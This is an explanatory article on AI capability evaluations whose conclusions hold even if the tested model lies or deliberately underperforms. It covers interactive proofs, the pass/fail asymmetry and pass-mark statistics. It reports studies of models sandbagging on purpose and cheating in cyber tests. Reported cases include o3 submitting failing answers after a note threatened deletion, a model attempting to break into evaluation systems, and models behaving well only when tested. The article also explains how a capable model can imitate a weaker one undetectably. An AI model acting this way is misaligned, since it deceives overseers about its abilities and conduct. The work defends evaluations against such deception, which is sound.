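# AI evaluations whose conclusions do not depend on the tested model's honesty

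## What it means for an evaluation not to rely on honesty

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, such as find a security hole in a program or spot the mistake in a laboratory protocol. Most such tests rely on the system trying its best and describing its own work truthfully. Neither assumption is safe with recent language models, because a system that can solve a hard problem may also be able to produce a believable wrong answer to it. Some researchers have therefore looked for tests whose conclusions hold even if the system lies or holds back. Much of the theory comes from the study of interactive proofs, a branch of theoretical computer science about how a weak but trusted party can check the claims of a strong party it has no reason to believe.

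The tested model is the system whose abilities are in question. The evaluator is the person, institute or trusted program that runs the test and draws the conclusion.

### Who acts on the result

The UK government set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. Some tests are question sets that a program marks. In others, the model acts as an agent, using tools and taking many steps on its own, for example inside a simulated computer network. AISI also runs trials with human volunteers to measure how much better they do a task with a model's help.

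Developers run tests of the same kind and tie their safeguards to the scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the company's flagship model in September, describes one test with 322 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments. Astra scored 55.78%, above the threshold of 31%, which is OpenAI's estimate of how an expert at the 80th percentile would score. Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of the four tests in this group, so OpenAI treats it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry (the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help towards known severe threats) and keeps the matching safeguards in place. If the scores had been low, OpenAI could have released the model with weaker safeguards under the same rule.

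### Where honesty comes in unnoticed

Evaluators can assume that a model is honest without stating it in the test plan. They do this most plainly when they rely on self-reports, asking the model what it can do or what it has just done. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, complain that outside testing mostly comes down to "effectively asking a machine whether it is safe". That is too harsh on tests with an answer key, but it describes self-reports well enough. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model in its cyber tests sometimes tried to cheat, by leaving the permitted scope or breaking an explicit rule. When AISI asked about it afterwards, the models did not consistently admit it, and they described the behaviour as wrong less than half of the time. Often their written reasoning did not mention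 it either. AISI allows that some of this may be honest misunderstanding, but the self-reports are unreliable either way.

The assumption of full effort is harder to notice. A score measures ability only if the model was trying, and the Astra card describes a test in which it was not always doing so. OpenAI gave the model 60 multiple-choice questions on the unwritten know-how of laboratory work, with a threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions fully, as its safety training had taught it to do. When OpenAI counted those cases as correct, the score rose to 90%, so whether Astra reached the threshold depended on how its refusals were scored. OpenAI could make this correction because refusals are visible. It could not have done so if the model had deliberately picked wrong options, because those would have looked like ordinary mistakes.

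An evaluation also relies on honesty when the evaluator accepts explanations it cannot check. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) describes a powerful system that writes programs in a way nobody else can follow, and a weaker, trusted system that could not write the programs itself but has to decide whether each one meets its specification. If the weaker system accepts a program because the accompanying explanation sounds right, its verdict depends on the explainer's honesty.

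### The evidence that models can sandbag

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. The evidence for it varies widely in strength, and most of it comes from models that were told or trained to do it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming AI with the earlier search for language in apes, points out that in the paper that coined the term, researchers simply instructed a model to give wrong answers where right ones might supply dangerous information.

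Models can certainly follow an instruction to underperform. When OpenAI told Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol to sandbag on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Models can also be trained to underperform. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* describes a team that trained an open-weight OpenAI model to give plausible wrong answers on command, which it did in up to 90% of cases. In an exercise at AISI, one group trained models to imitate weaker ones very closely.

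Spontaneous cases are rarer and more doubtful. The best known is described in *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis by the policy think tank IAPS. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test along with a hidden note, according to which high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers but submitted answers that earned a failing score. The testers had given it a reason to preserve itself but no instruction to do so, and researchers still disagree about whether self-preservation or confusion explains the result. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti Scheming* quotes a draft passage about another case, a sandbagging test whose prompt gave the model no goal to pursue. A version of OpenAI's o4-mini sandbagged in 0 of 600 samples before further capability training and in 14 of 600 after it.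 The researchers left the passage out of their final paper because they had not had time to validate the result properly.

However, several searches for sandbagging have found none. AISI went through more than 2,700 transcripts of its own past tests and found no model reasoning about an intent to underperform. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Claude Opus 5 had found no sandbagging. How reassuring these results are depends on how well the monitors work, and OpenAI says its own monitors would probably not catch covert sandbagging reliably. Spontaneous sandbagging may well be rare in current models, but that is little help to an evaluator who has to certify one particular model. They would prefer a test whose conclusion holds whether or not the model is sandbagging.

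### Provers, verifiers and soundness

Goldwasser and colleagues worked out the standard for such a test in 1985, with no thought of language models. Their setting has two parties. The prover is untrusted, usually powerful, and argues for a claim. The verifier is trusted, usually weaker, and decides whether to accept it. An interactive proof is an exchange of questions and answers between them that satisfies two conditions, which Hammond and Adam-Day state as follows:

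- Completeness: if the claim is true and the prover defends it as the protocol prescribes, the verifier accepts with probability at least $1-\epsilon_c$.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier rejects with probability at least $1-\epsilon_s$, for any prover whatsoever.

The two error rates must add up to less than 1. This rules out a verifier that ignores the prover and accepts with a fixed probability $p$, because it would reject true claims at rate $1-p$ and accept false ones at rate $p$, which add up to 1.

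Completeness concerns a single prover, one that is trying to convince the verifier, whereas soundness sets a limit that holds for "any prover whatsoever." That includes provers that answer at random, lie cleverly, or have studied the verifier's method in full. A prover's motive can only affect which strategy it chooses, and the limit holds for every strategy. The evaluator therefore needs no theory of what the model wants or whether it wants anything.

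Lie detection is different because a detector has to assume something about how liars behave. *Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026) studies models that hide a goal while they think someone is watching. It tested 13 open-weight models, found none that did this reliably, and used artificial examples instead, most of them made by prompting. A method that works on artificial liars may not work on natural ones. Soundness avoids this problem, but the guarantee rests on other assumptions, which a small example illustrates.

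### Two pens

A company claims that its system can tell two pens apart. The pens look identical to the examiner. She holds one in each hand in front of the system's camera, then puts both behind her back and tosses a coin. She swaps the pens if the coin lands heads and leaves them as they were if it lands tails. Then she shows them again and asks the system whether she swapped them.

Suppose that the system sees no difference between the pens. Then the second view is the same to it whichever way the coin fell, and its answer cannot depend on the coin. Say it answers "swapped" with probability $q$. It is right with probability

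$$\tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

and $q$ has dropped out, so no way of answering beats any other. With a fresh toss each round, the chance of ten right answers in ten rounds is $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. This is the soundness error, and the examiner has reached it without being able to see the difference herself.

She relies on the coin instead of the system's honesty. The coin has to be fair and the system must not learn how it landed, so a mirror behind her or a telltale movement of her shoulder would ruin the test. She also has to be careful about what she concludes. If one pen has a scratch she never noticed, a system that sees the scratch will pass. That is the right result if the claim was that the system can tell the pens apart, but a claim that it recognises two shades of blue would need a better test.

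Completeness also requires care, because a system that sees the difference but slips in 5% of rounds will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. If the examiner instead runs 20 rounds and accepts 17 or more right answers, that system passes about 98% of the time, while one that is guessing passes about once in 780 attempts. More rounds improve both figures.

A system that can tell the pens apart can hide this by guessing at random or saying "not swapped" every time, and its record will look just like that of a system that can't tell them apart. A pass therefore supports the lower-bound claim that the system can do at least this much, but a failure does not support the upper-bound claim that it can do no more. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a general form of this asymmetry: a system can always act as though it does not distinguish two inputs, but it can act as though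 it does only if it actually distinguishes them.

A model that deliberately underperforms may still reveal that it knows the answers. With two options per round, ten wrong answers in ten rounds are as unlikely by guessing as ten right ones. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) traces the idea to neuropsychology, where clinicians use forced-choice tests to catch patients who feign impairment: someone who scores well below chance must know the right answers in order to avoid them. But this catches only those who avoid the right answer often enough to score well below chance. When told to underperform, the small language models in that study tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answer.

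The classic interactive proof that two graphs differ has the same form as the pen test. A graph is a set of numbered points with lines between some of them, and two graphs count as the same if renumbering the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs by tossing a coin, renumbers its points at random, shows the prover the result, and asks which graph it came from. If the graphs differ, a prover with enough computing power can always tell. If they are the same, the renumbered copy could equally well have come from either, so even the most powerful prover can only guess. This limit applies to every prover because the claim is about the graphs. The pen claim is about one system, so its limit applies only if that system cannot see the difference and has no help from anyone who can, but it then holds whatever strategy the system uses.

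### Who might be deceiving

A tested model may have outside help in misleading the evaluator, because its developer may also have something to hide. If only the model is deceptive, the developer can help the evaluator by handing over logs, giving access to the model's internals and allowing further training. The model may also try to look better than it is. AISI once misconfigured a cyber test so that no solution existed, and the model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. If it had obtained the answer that way, its pass would have been weak evidence of the skill AISI meant to measure.

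Even when a model cooperates fully, a deceptive developer can mislead by choosing which results to report. If a system that cannot tell the pens apart takes the ten-round test 100 times, it has about a 9% chance of at least one perfect run, and the developer can publish only that run. A developer can also lower a model's scores. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which a model's handlers could shape its evaluation scores at will. Tlaie and Farrell argue for outside evaluators because commercial priorities constrain a company's review of its own product. An outside evaluator who can question the model directly avoids most of these problems, if the developer means to release that same model.

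In the worst case, the model and its developer deceive the evaluator together. A developer could train a model to pass for a weaker one, as AISI's researchers did in their exercise, and then vouch for the low score. Comparing the model's answers with the developer's records won't reveal the deception, because the two will agree. The evaluator can then rely only on things neither of them controls, such as secret random choices, a trusted computer, or facts that a third party can confirm.

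An evaluator has to decide early whom to distrust and what to claim. A claim that the model has at least some level of ability (a lower bound) is far easier to defend than a claim that it has no more than that (an upper bound). To show that the model has an ability, the evaluator needs tasks that require the ability and have answers the evaluator can check. If the evaluator cannot check the answers, the model has to defend them under questioning. The developer's results need an audit before anyone relies on them. The evaluator should turn last to claims that the model lacks an ability. A model's failure on a penetration test does not support such a claim, and the evaluator needs either some control over the model's effort, through training or incentives, or an explicit assumption about that effort.

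## Which conclusions a deceptive model can and cannot spoil

Before running a test, an evaluator should know what they would conclude from each possible result, because the same score can support one claim well and another not at all. The claims it supports often depend on what the model was trying to do, and the evaluator usually cannot observe that.

### Two aims and two results

Suppose a model takes a test that it cannot pass through luck, leaked answers or outside help. It tries to look either capable or incapable, and it either passes or fails.

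| | The model passes | The model fails |
|---|---|---|
| It aims to look able | It has the ability | It probably lacks the ability, at least under these test conditions |
| It aims to look unable | It has the ability and failed to hide it | Nothing follows about the ability |

The evaluator can see whether the model passed or failed, but not whether it was trying to pass. A pass is evidence that the model can do the task, whatever it was aiming at. A failure is evidence of inability only if the evaluator has a separate reason to believe that the model was trying. A score far below chance is an exception, because it suggests that the model recognized the right answers and avoided them.

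Unfortunately, people often want to use a model's failure as evidence. Under rules like OpenAI's, a developer needs low scores to justify lighter safeguards, so a model that preferred fewer restrictions would have a reason to score low.

Even a lower-bound claim needs careful wording. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a system that correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions. The system will probably do about as well on more questions from the same set, but real attacks are not limited to such questions, and with more freedom it may do much better. The safest claim is therefore that the model answers at least this share of questions of this kind under these conditions. To claim that the model could help a real attacker, an evaluator must also argue that the questions resemble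 the attacker's work.

### What an evaluator can tell apart

Mahran's preprint derives the asymmetry between passing and failing from what the evaluator and the model can each tell apart. In one example, a worked solution to a problem has either valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, so there are twenty possible solutions. A judge with an answer key reads only the final digit, so for each of the ten digits it must treat the valid and the flawed solution alike.

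Mahran calls such a division of the possible inputs a partition, and its groups cells. An agent $A$ has a perception map $P_A$, and two inputs $s$ and $s'$ share a cell when $P_A(s) = P_A(s')$. The theory's one axiom is that what an agent does depends on the input only through $P_A(s)$, so an agent gives the same reply to every input in a cell. One agent is at least as sharp as another if it separates every pair of inputs that the other separates. A model that reads both the reasoning and the digit is sharper than the judge. Some agents are not comparable, such as the judge and a model that reads the reasoning but mistakes every 8 for a 3.

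In the echo test, the evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply that it cannot tell apart from that input. For example, the judge might send a flawed solution ending in 7 and would then accept any solution ending in 7. The echo test is a poor test of mathematics, but it is useful for proving things about other tests. Here, an evaluator can grade a test if any two inputs that look the same to the evaluator have the same acceptable replies. Mahran proves that, as long as every cell contains at least one possible reply, passing the echo test reveals everything that passing such a test would reveal about what the model can tell apart.

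By Theorem 7, a sharper system can imitate a coarser one, and the proof gives the method. The model works out which of the evaluator's cells an input belongs to, ignores everything else about the input, and gives the reply that a coarser system would give for that cell. In the example, the model that reads everything receives a flawed solution ending in 7, ignores the flaw and sends back a valid solution ending in 7. It passes on all twenty inputs this way. A system that reads only digits and always replies with a valid solution would send the same twenty replies.

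Theorem 9 covers the opposite case, in which a coarser system tries to hide its shortfall. To a model that mistakes 8 for 3, a valid solution ending in 3 and a valid solution ending in 8 look identical, so it has to give both the same reply. No reply ends in both digits, so the model fails on at least one of the two inputs. Replying at random helps only a little. If the reply ends in 3 with probability $\lambda$, it ends in 8 with probability at most $1-\lambda$, and the chance of passing on both inputs is at most

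$$\lambda(1-\lambda) \le \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

If the evaluator sends each input five times, the chance of passing all ten is at most $(1/4)^5$, or 1 in 1,024.

Corollary 11 combines the two theorems. A model that passes the echo test on every input separates everything the evaluator separates. Passing therefore gives a lower bound on the model's sharpness but no upper bound, because a much sharper model could pass too. A failure shows that the model misses some distinction only if the model is cooperative, meaning that it passes whenever it can.

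A more discerning judge raises this floor, but harder questions and better prompts do not. If the judge also checks the reasoning, a pass establishes that the model reads the reasoning. A model that reads everything can hide this by continuing to reply with valid solutions, and it will fail on every flawed one, as will a model that reads only digits. The judge can therefore confirm one more ability but still cannot tell whether a model that fails is hiding that ability or lacks it.

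### Why failure is a poor sign of hiding

Corollary 12 shows that a sandbagging detector that flags every model failing the echo test can flag honest models and miss deceptive ones. With the original judge, it flags the honest model that mistakes 8 for 3 and never flags the model that secretly reads the reasoning.

A detector of this kind could still do well in a published experiment, because it will sometimes catch models that hide their abilities clumsily. Researchers who test it only on hiding models may report a respectable detection rate. Mahran recommends adding a control group of honestly weak models that perform at the level the hiding models pretend to have. If the detector flags the control group just as often, it is detecting weak performance rather than hidden ability.

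By Corollary 17, a model that is at least as sharp as some weaker system can imitate that system's behaviour exactly. No evaluator who sees only behaviour can then tell the two apart, however sharp the evaluator is.

The same point is easy to see with probabilities. Suppose the evaluator starts with a 10% belief that the model is hiding an ability and a 90% belief that it is honestly weak. The model then answers a series of questions. Let $L$ be the probability that an honestly weak model would give exactly those answers. A perfect imitator gives them with the same probability, so by Bayes' rule the chance that the model is hiding something is now

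$$\frac{0.1 \times L}{0.1 \times L + 0.9 \times L} = 0.1.$$

$L$ cancels out whether there were ten questions or a million.

A failure can still inform an evaluator who thought the model might be strong and honest. An evaluator might begin with 45% for strong and honest, 50% for weak and honest, and 5% for hiding its ability. A clear failure rules out the first possibility and raises the chance of hiding from 5% to about 9%. Further questions will not change that figure, because hiding remains a tenth as likely as honest weakness.

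An evaluator can learn more when a model hiding its ability imitates a weak model imperfectly. Suppose that on four-option questions, honestly weak models choose one tempting option in 60% of their wrong answers, while a hiding model chooses evenly among the three wrong options. If a model makes 20 mistakes and only 7 are the tempting kind, an evaluator who initially put the chance of hiding at 10% would raise it to about 58%. But this calculation relies on knowing how honest models make mistakes. An honest model with unusual habits would look just as suspicious, and Mahran points out that any behaviour could come from some possible honest system.

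*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* describes one such trace. When told to underperform, Llama-3-8B, a small model, chose option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1% of the time. An evaluator could notice that pattern, but according to the paper, a more sophisticated model could score low while keeping a normal spread of answers.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from January 2025, suggests looking at the whole pattern of a model's abilities. Models tend to do worse on harder questions, and a model that held back on only a few important tasks might show an odd dip there. This works where evaluators know what normal performance looks like. The post's own counterexample is a model's ability to manipulate its internal states to fool a detector, where a dip would go unnoticed because nobody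 knows how good a model should be at it.

Haroen and colleagues compare a model with itself, so they don't need a normal model as a baseline. They give the model 20 ordinary data-analysis questions with and without a note. The note presents the questions as a test of the model's ability to sabotage research, and says that versions scoring above a ceiling will be trained to remove that ability. A lower score with the note would suggest sandbagging. However, the comparison works only if the model believes the note and does its best without it. A model that held back in both conditions would show no difference.

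### How far the theorems reach

Theorem 7 shows that a suitable imitation exists, but a model may be unable to compute it. To copy a particular weak model exactly, the stronger model would have to know which questions the weak one gets wrong and what wrong answers it gives, which may be harder than answering the questions correctly. But the copy only has to satisfy the evaluator, who may have no particular weak model in mind. AISI's exercise suggests that training can make an imitation very close. Detection depends on how good the imitation is and how much the evaluator knows about how honest weak models behave, neither of which the theory quantifies.

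The theory also assumes that the model has no memory between questions. If the evaluator always alternated the two inputs, a model with memory could pass by answering "3" and "8" in turn, without telling the inputs apart. Sending the inputs in random order prevents this, as the coin did with the pens. With a simple question set, the evaluator can start a new session for each question, but the theorems don't cover an agent that keeps notes during a long task.

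A more serious limit is that telling inputs apart is necessary for competence but not sufficient. If two questions have no correct answer in common, a model that cannot tell them apart must get at least one wrong, but a model that can tell them apart may still get both wrong. A language model that can repeat its prompt word for word distinguishes every prompt from every other, so it can pass any echo test without understanding anything. Mahran accepts this. Theorem 9 can therefore reveal very few failures in such models, and a pass establishes only a low minimum level of ability. To show that a model can do a task, the evaluator has to test it on the task itself.

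The guarantee for the floor also requires the evaluator to try every input, which is possible with twenty worked solutions but not with ordinary prompts. The result about hiding remains the most useful. It is close to a truism, since two systems that always give the same answers will look the same. The theory adds that a model capable enough to do a task can always give such answers, and that pressing it harder does not prevent this.

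### A plainer argument for the same limit

Barnett and Thiergart also conclude that evaluations give only lower bounds, but their main argument does not depend on the model being deceptive. A test may miss an ability because the evaluator has not found the right prompt, tools or training. On one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer-overflow bugs, which let an attacker write past the end of a block of memory. Project Naptime later gave GPT-4 Turbo better supporting software, and the model then exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Taking 5% as the model's limit would have understated its success rate by a factor of twenty, even though the model had hidden nothing.

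The two arguments call for different remedies. More work on prompts and tools helps when an evaluator has missed an ability, but not when a model keeps up a perfect imitation. Corollary 17 does not cover training, because training changes the model.

Redwood Research disagrees about what evaluations are for, and defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound. Its post reaches that bound by adding assumptions and narrowing the claim. For example, a developer might hire 100 full-time contractors to try to get dangerous help out of a model. If they fail, the developer can argue that lone terrorists, who have less skill and less time, will fail too. Barnett and Thiergart accept this kind of argument in principle, but doubt that current evaluations are good enough to support it. The resulting claim is about what certain people could get out of the model, which may be enough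 for a decision about misuse. The argument still fails if the model recognises the contractors and holds back only for them.

### Claims about how a model will behave

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes what a system can do (its capabilities) from what it tends to do (its propensities). Evan Hubinger's *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) draws a similar line between testing whether a model could do something if it tried and testing when it would try. The two are hard to separate even in ordinary scores. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that systems with similar abilities differed predictably in their performance on some tasks because of propensities such as risk aversion.

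Claims about good conduct are harder to support than claims about ability. A model can't pass a test of ability without having the ability, but a model that intends to misbehave later can pass a test of conduct by behaving well while the test lasts. A test of conduct can therefore establish misconduct, but a pass can be misleading. Barnett and Thiergart make this point about honeypots, staged situations in which a model could apparently do harm unnoticed. A honeypot may catch a model misbehaving, but good behaviour there is not robust evidence that the model would behave well elsewhere.

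*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that if models can detect any signal that a test is under way, a finite set of behavioural tests cannot distinguish a well-behaved model from one that behaves well only when tested. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when its prompt openly signalled an evaluation. The model behaved differently when the prompt only implied one. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce such a model, but it does not measure how often one arises by accident.

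A model need not recognise tests for this problem to arise, because bad behaviour may simply depend on something that tests rarely include. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that engineers hardly ever test in snow and then sell to someone who lives where it always snows. If the trigger appears in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of test inputs, random testing needs

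$$m \ge \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

inputs to meet it at least once with probability $1-\eta$. For a one-in-a-million trigger and 95% confidence, that is about three million inputs. Choosing the inputs cleverly does not help in the worst case. Srivastava constructs triggers that are spread at random, so each input has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of hitting one, whatever the evaluator has learned from earlier answers.

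A model might also wait to misbehave until it sees something that no evaluator can produce. Hubinger cites an example from Paul Christiano, in which a model looks out for the factors of RSA-2048, a number that is extremely hard to factor. The model can check proposed factors by multiplying them, but evaluators cannot put the factors in a test without first finding them. A model this cautious would also miss most of its chances to misbehave after release, so the example is more useful for showing a limit on what testing can prove than for predicting how models will act.

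Another advantage of testing ability is that an evaluator can train a model on a task to find out whether it can do it. Hubinger notes that this gives little information about conduct, since it shows what the model does after training rather than what it would have done by default.

### Asking the model

Tests cover few situations, and Corollary 15 shows that evaluators cannot rely on a model's reports about the rest if it chooses those reports strategically. If the model falsely claims that it can tell two inputs apart, the evaluator can send it both and watch it fail. But a model that can tell them apart can deny it and behave accordingly, and no behavioural test will prove the denial false. Even an honest model cannot report from its own perception that two inputs differ if they look identical to it.

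Models are also poor at predicting their own success. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models how likely they were to succeed at each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, although most did better than chance at telling which tasks they could do. In another experiment, the researchers offered models a series of nine paid contracts, choosing the tasks so that a model could do only half of them. Even after seeing their own failures, the models kept predicting success rates above 50%. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports the same tendency in newer models on command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on the easier of two benchmarks and 15 on the harder one. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38 and 41 points.

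Most of these errors are overestimates of ability, which testing can correct. A model that expects to solve a task but fails does not mislead an evaluator who has it attempt the task.

Models' reports about their own conduct are worse. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour, such as how often they would give up a correct answer under pressure, with what they actually did. Across nine evaluations the average correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. But asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, so they seemed to be drawing on general knowledge of AI systems. They also estimated rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

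*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) finds that current models have some measurable skill at describing their own behaviour and that training increases it. The paper does not treat these gains as direct evidence that models have special access to the causes of their outputs. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on records of its behaviour also changed that behaviour, so the trained model was partly describing how it behaved before the training.

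An evaluator can still use self-reports to decide what to test. If a model reports that it can find a certain kind of security hole, the evaluator can give it a program that contains one. If the model finds the hole, that is evidence of the ability, regardless of why the model reported it.

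## Showing that a system has an ability when the answers can be checked

A pass is good evidence of an ability only if the evaluator has ruled out other ways of getting the answers right. Suppose the claim is that a model can repair faulty computer programs. The evaluator can take working programs, put an error into each, and run the model's repaired versions to see whether they work again. The test then has five steps:

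1. Fix the task distribution, which is the rule for drawing tasks. For example, each program might have 200 to 500 lines and contain a random kind of error in a random place.
2. Draw new tasks by this rule after the developer has finished training the model, and keep them secret until the test.
3. Isolate the model so that it cannot look up answers or get help, and start a new session for each task.
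4. Score the answers with a check that the model cannot influence, preferably on a separate computer that receives only the answers.
5. Choose the number of tasks and the pass mark before seeing any results.

The result applies only to tasks from this distribution, and errors an evaluator plants may be easier to find than errors programmers make by accident.

### What a pass proves

The reasoning behind such tests comes from cryptography. Yung (1990), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Computational Power*, imagines that the US National Security Agency announces a fast way to factor large numbers but keeps the method secret. Outsiders could still test the claim by drawing large numbers at random, asking the agency for the factors, and believing the claim if it factored at least three quarters of them. Multiplying two large primes is easy, so such tasks are easy to set and check, but recovering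 the primes from their product is extremely hard as far as anyone knows. An impostor who could factor at most half of such numbers would almost certainly fail a long enough test.

*Proving Computational Ability*, which Bellare and Goldreich finished in 1992 and published in 2011, turned this idea into a general definition. A prover has an ability if someone else could use the prover to solve the task. The definition represents this user as a program called an extractor, which can question the prover any number of times but sees only its answers. A test is a proof of ability if a single extractor can solve the task with the help of any prover that passes often enough.

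"Often enough" has an exact meaning. Let $x$ be the problem description that both sides receive, $p(x)$ the probability that the prover passes, and $\kappa(x)$ the error of the test. Whenever $p(x)$ is greater than $\kappa(x)$, the extractor must solve the task in an expected number of steps of at most

$$\frac{|x|^c}{p(x)-\kappa(x)},$$

where $|x|$ is the length of the description and $c$ is a constant that is the same for every prover. With an error of 0.01, a prover that passes with probability 0.51 makes the denominator 0.5. A prover that passes with probability 0.02 makes it 0.01, so the bound is fifty times as large. The definition promises nothing about a prover that passes with probability 0.01 or less, since it may be passing by luck. It also requires that some prover can pass every time, which rules out tests that are impossible to pass.

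Bellare and Goldreich's first example is a function that scrambles strings of $n$ bits. Anyone can scramble a string, but unscrambling one takes either enormous computing power or a secret key. The verifier sends one random string $v$, scrambles the prover's answer $y$, and accepts if the result is $v$. Bellare and Goldreich prove that this test has an error of zero, so an extractor can use any prover with a positive chance $p$ of passing to unscramble strings, in a time proportional to $1/p$.

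The proof is difficult because the extractor has no information about which strings the prover is good at. A prover that passes 1% of the time might always unscramble the same 1% of strings, or it might have a 1% chance of unscrambling any string. In the first case the extractor should try many strings once each, and in the second it should try one string many times. It therefore runs both searches and a series of intermediate ones. These all take about the same total number of attempts, because a search that repeats each string more often needs fewer strings.

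The two kinds of prover also support different claims. Bellare and Goldreich say that a machine "solves" a task if it can ask for new instances until it finds one it can do, and that it "strongly solves" the task if it can do the instance it is given. A prover that always unscrambles the same 1% of strings can solve the task only in the first sense. In tests of dangerous abilities, the difference matters because a model that finds a security hole in one program out of fifty could help an attacker who doesn't care which program they break into, but would probably be useless to someone with a single target. An evaluator should state which claim the test supports.

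The definition assumes that the extractor can return the prover to an earlier state and question it again. Someone with a language model's weights can do this by rerunning the model under the same conditions. An ordinary user cannot, and the model might refuse to do for that user what it did in the test, so a proof of ability does not show that the system will use the ability on request.

### Choosing the pass mark

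In practice an evaluator sees the result of one test and never learns $p$, but they can choose a pass mark that a model without the ability would rarely reach. Suppose the claim is that a model solves more than 60% of the tasks in the distribution. The evaluator sets 100 tasks and wants at most a 1% chance of certifying the claim if it is false.

Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average of many independent trials comes out far above its expected value. If the true success rate is at most 0.6, the chance of scoring $0.6+t$ or more on $n$ tasks is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this limit to 0.01 for 100 tasks gives

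$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln 100}{200}}\approx 0.152.$$

The model therefore needs at least 75.2 correct answers, which means 76.

Hoeffding's inequality also covers tasks with partial credit, so it is stricter than necessary when every answer is simply right or wrong. In that case the evaluator can calculate the chance of $m$ or more correct answers exactly:

$$\sum_{k=m}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{100-k}.$$

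This comes to 1.5% for 71 correct answers and 0.84% for 72, so the exact pass mark is 72. The lower mark makes a large difference for models that have the ability.

| True success rate | Chance of passing with a mark of 72 | Chance of passing with a mark of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.84% | 0.06% |
| 70% | 38% | 11% |
| 80% | 98% | 87% |

In Bellare and Goldreich's terms, 0.84% is the error of this test. Any model with a higher chance of passing must have a success rate above 60%, so someone running it under the same conditions would need to give it fewer than two tasks on average to get one solved.

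With 100 tasks, a model whose true rate is 70% will usually fail even though the claim about it is true. With 1,000 tasks, the mark from Hoeffding's inequality falls to 648 (64.8%), and this model would almost always pass. For a narrower gap, *KinyaMed* (2026), a paper on how to specify collections of language data, calculates that 710 questions are needed for an 80% chance of showing that accuracy is above 82% when it is really 86%. The paper uses exact calculations because the usual bell-curve approximation fails at rates close to 0 or 1. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against that approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

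These calculations assume that the tasks are independent. The questions in *KinyaMed* come from a small set of seed phrases, and questions from the same seed resemble one another, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of seeds than to the number of questions. The same problem would arise if an evaluator made 100 repair tasks by planting ten similar errors in each of ten programs. In the worst case, the 100 tasks would be no more informative than a test with ten tasks, where a model would have to get all ten right to show a success rate above 60% with the same 1% limit.

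The evaluator also has to keep to the plan, because watching the running score and stopping when it looks good gives the model many chances to pass by luck. *Cer-Eval* (2025) shows that an evaluator can safely stop early if the stopping rule accounts for these repeated looks. This makes the rule slightly stricter, but the test can still finish with far fewer questions than a fixed-length test. Trying several prompts causes a similar problem. If an evaluator tries ten prompts on the same 100 tasks and reports the best score, the chance of a false certificate can rise from 0.84% to as much as 8.4%. It is better to choose the prompt on practice tasks and then use new tasks for the certificate.

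### When the model fails on purpose

Suppose a model solves at most 60% of the tasks when it does its best. Failing on purpose can only lower its score, so its chance of reaching 72 is still at most 0.84%. This holds for any strategy, including deciding task by task whether to try based on how the test has gone so far, because each task is a new random draw on which its chance of success is at most 60%.

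Failing tasks on purpose can only keep a model from being certified. A model that could solve 90% of the tasks but spoils a third of its correct answers will score about 60 and fail, so the evaluator certifies nothing. If it spoils only a tenth of them, it will score about 81 and pass. The evaluator could instead report a minimum success rate by subtracting Hoeffding's margin of 15.2 percentage points from the score. A score of 81 would then support the claim that the model's success rate is at least about 66%, which is true but well below its real ability.

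### Leaked tasks and outside help

This assumes that right answers come from the ability being tested, but a model can also remember answers from its training. Suppose it remembers leaked answers to 20 of the 100 tasks and has a 60% chance of solving each of the others. Its chance of getting at least 72 right is then about 21%, compared with 0.84% if no answers had leaked.

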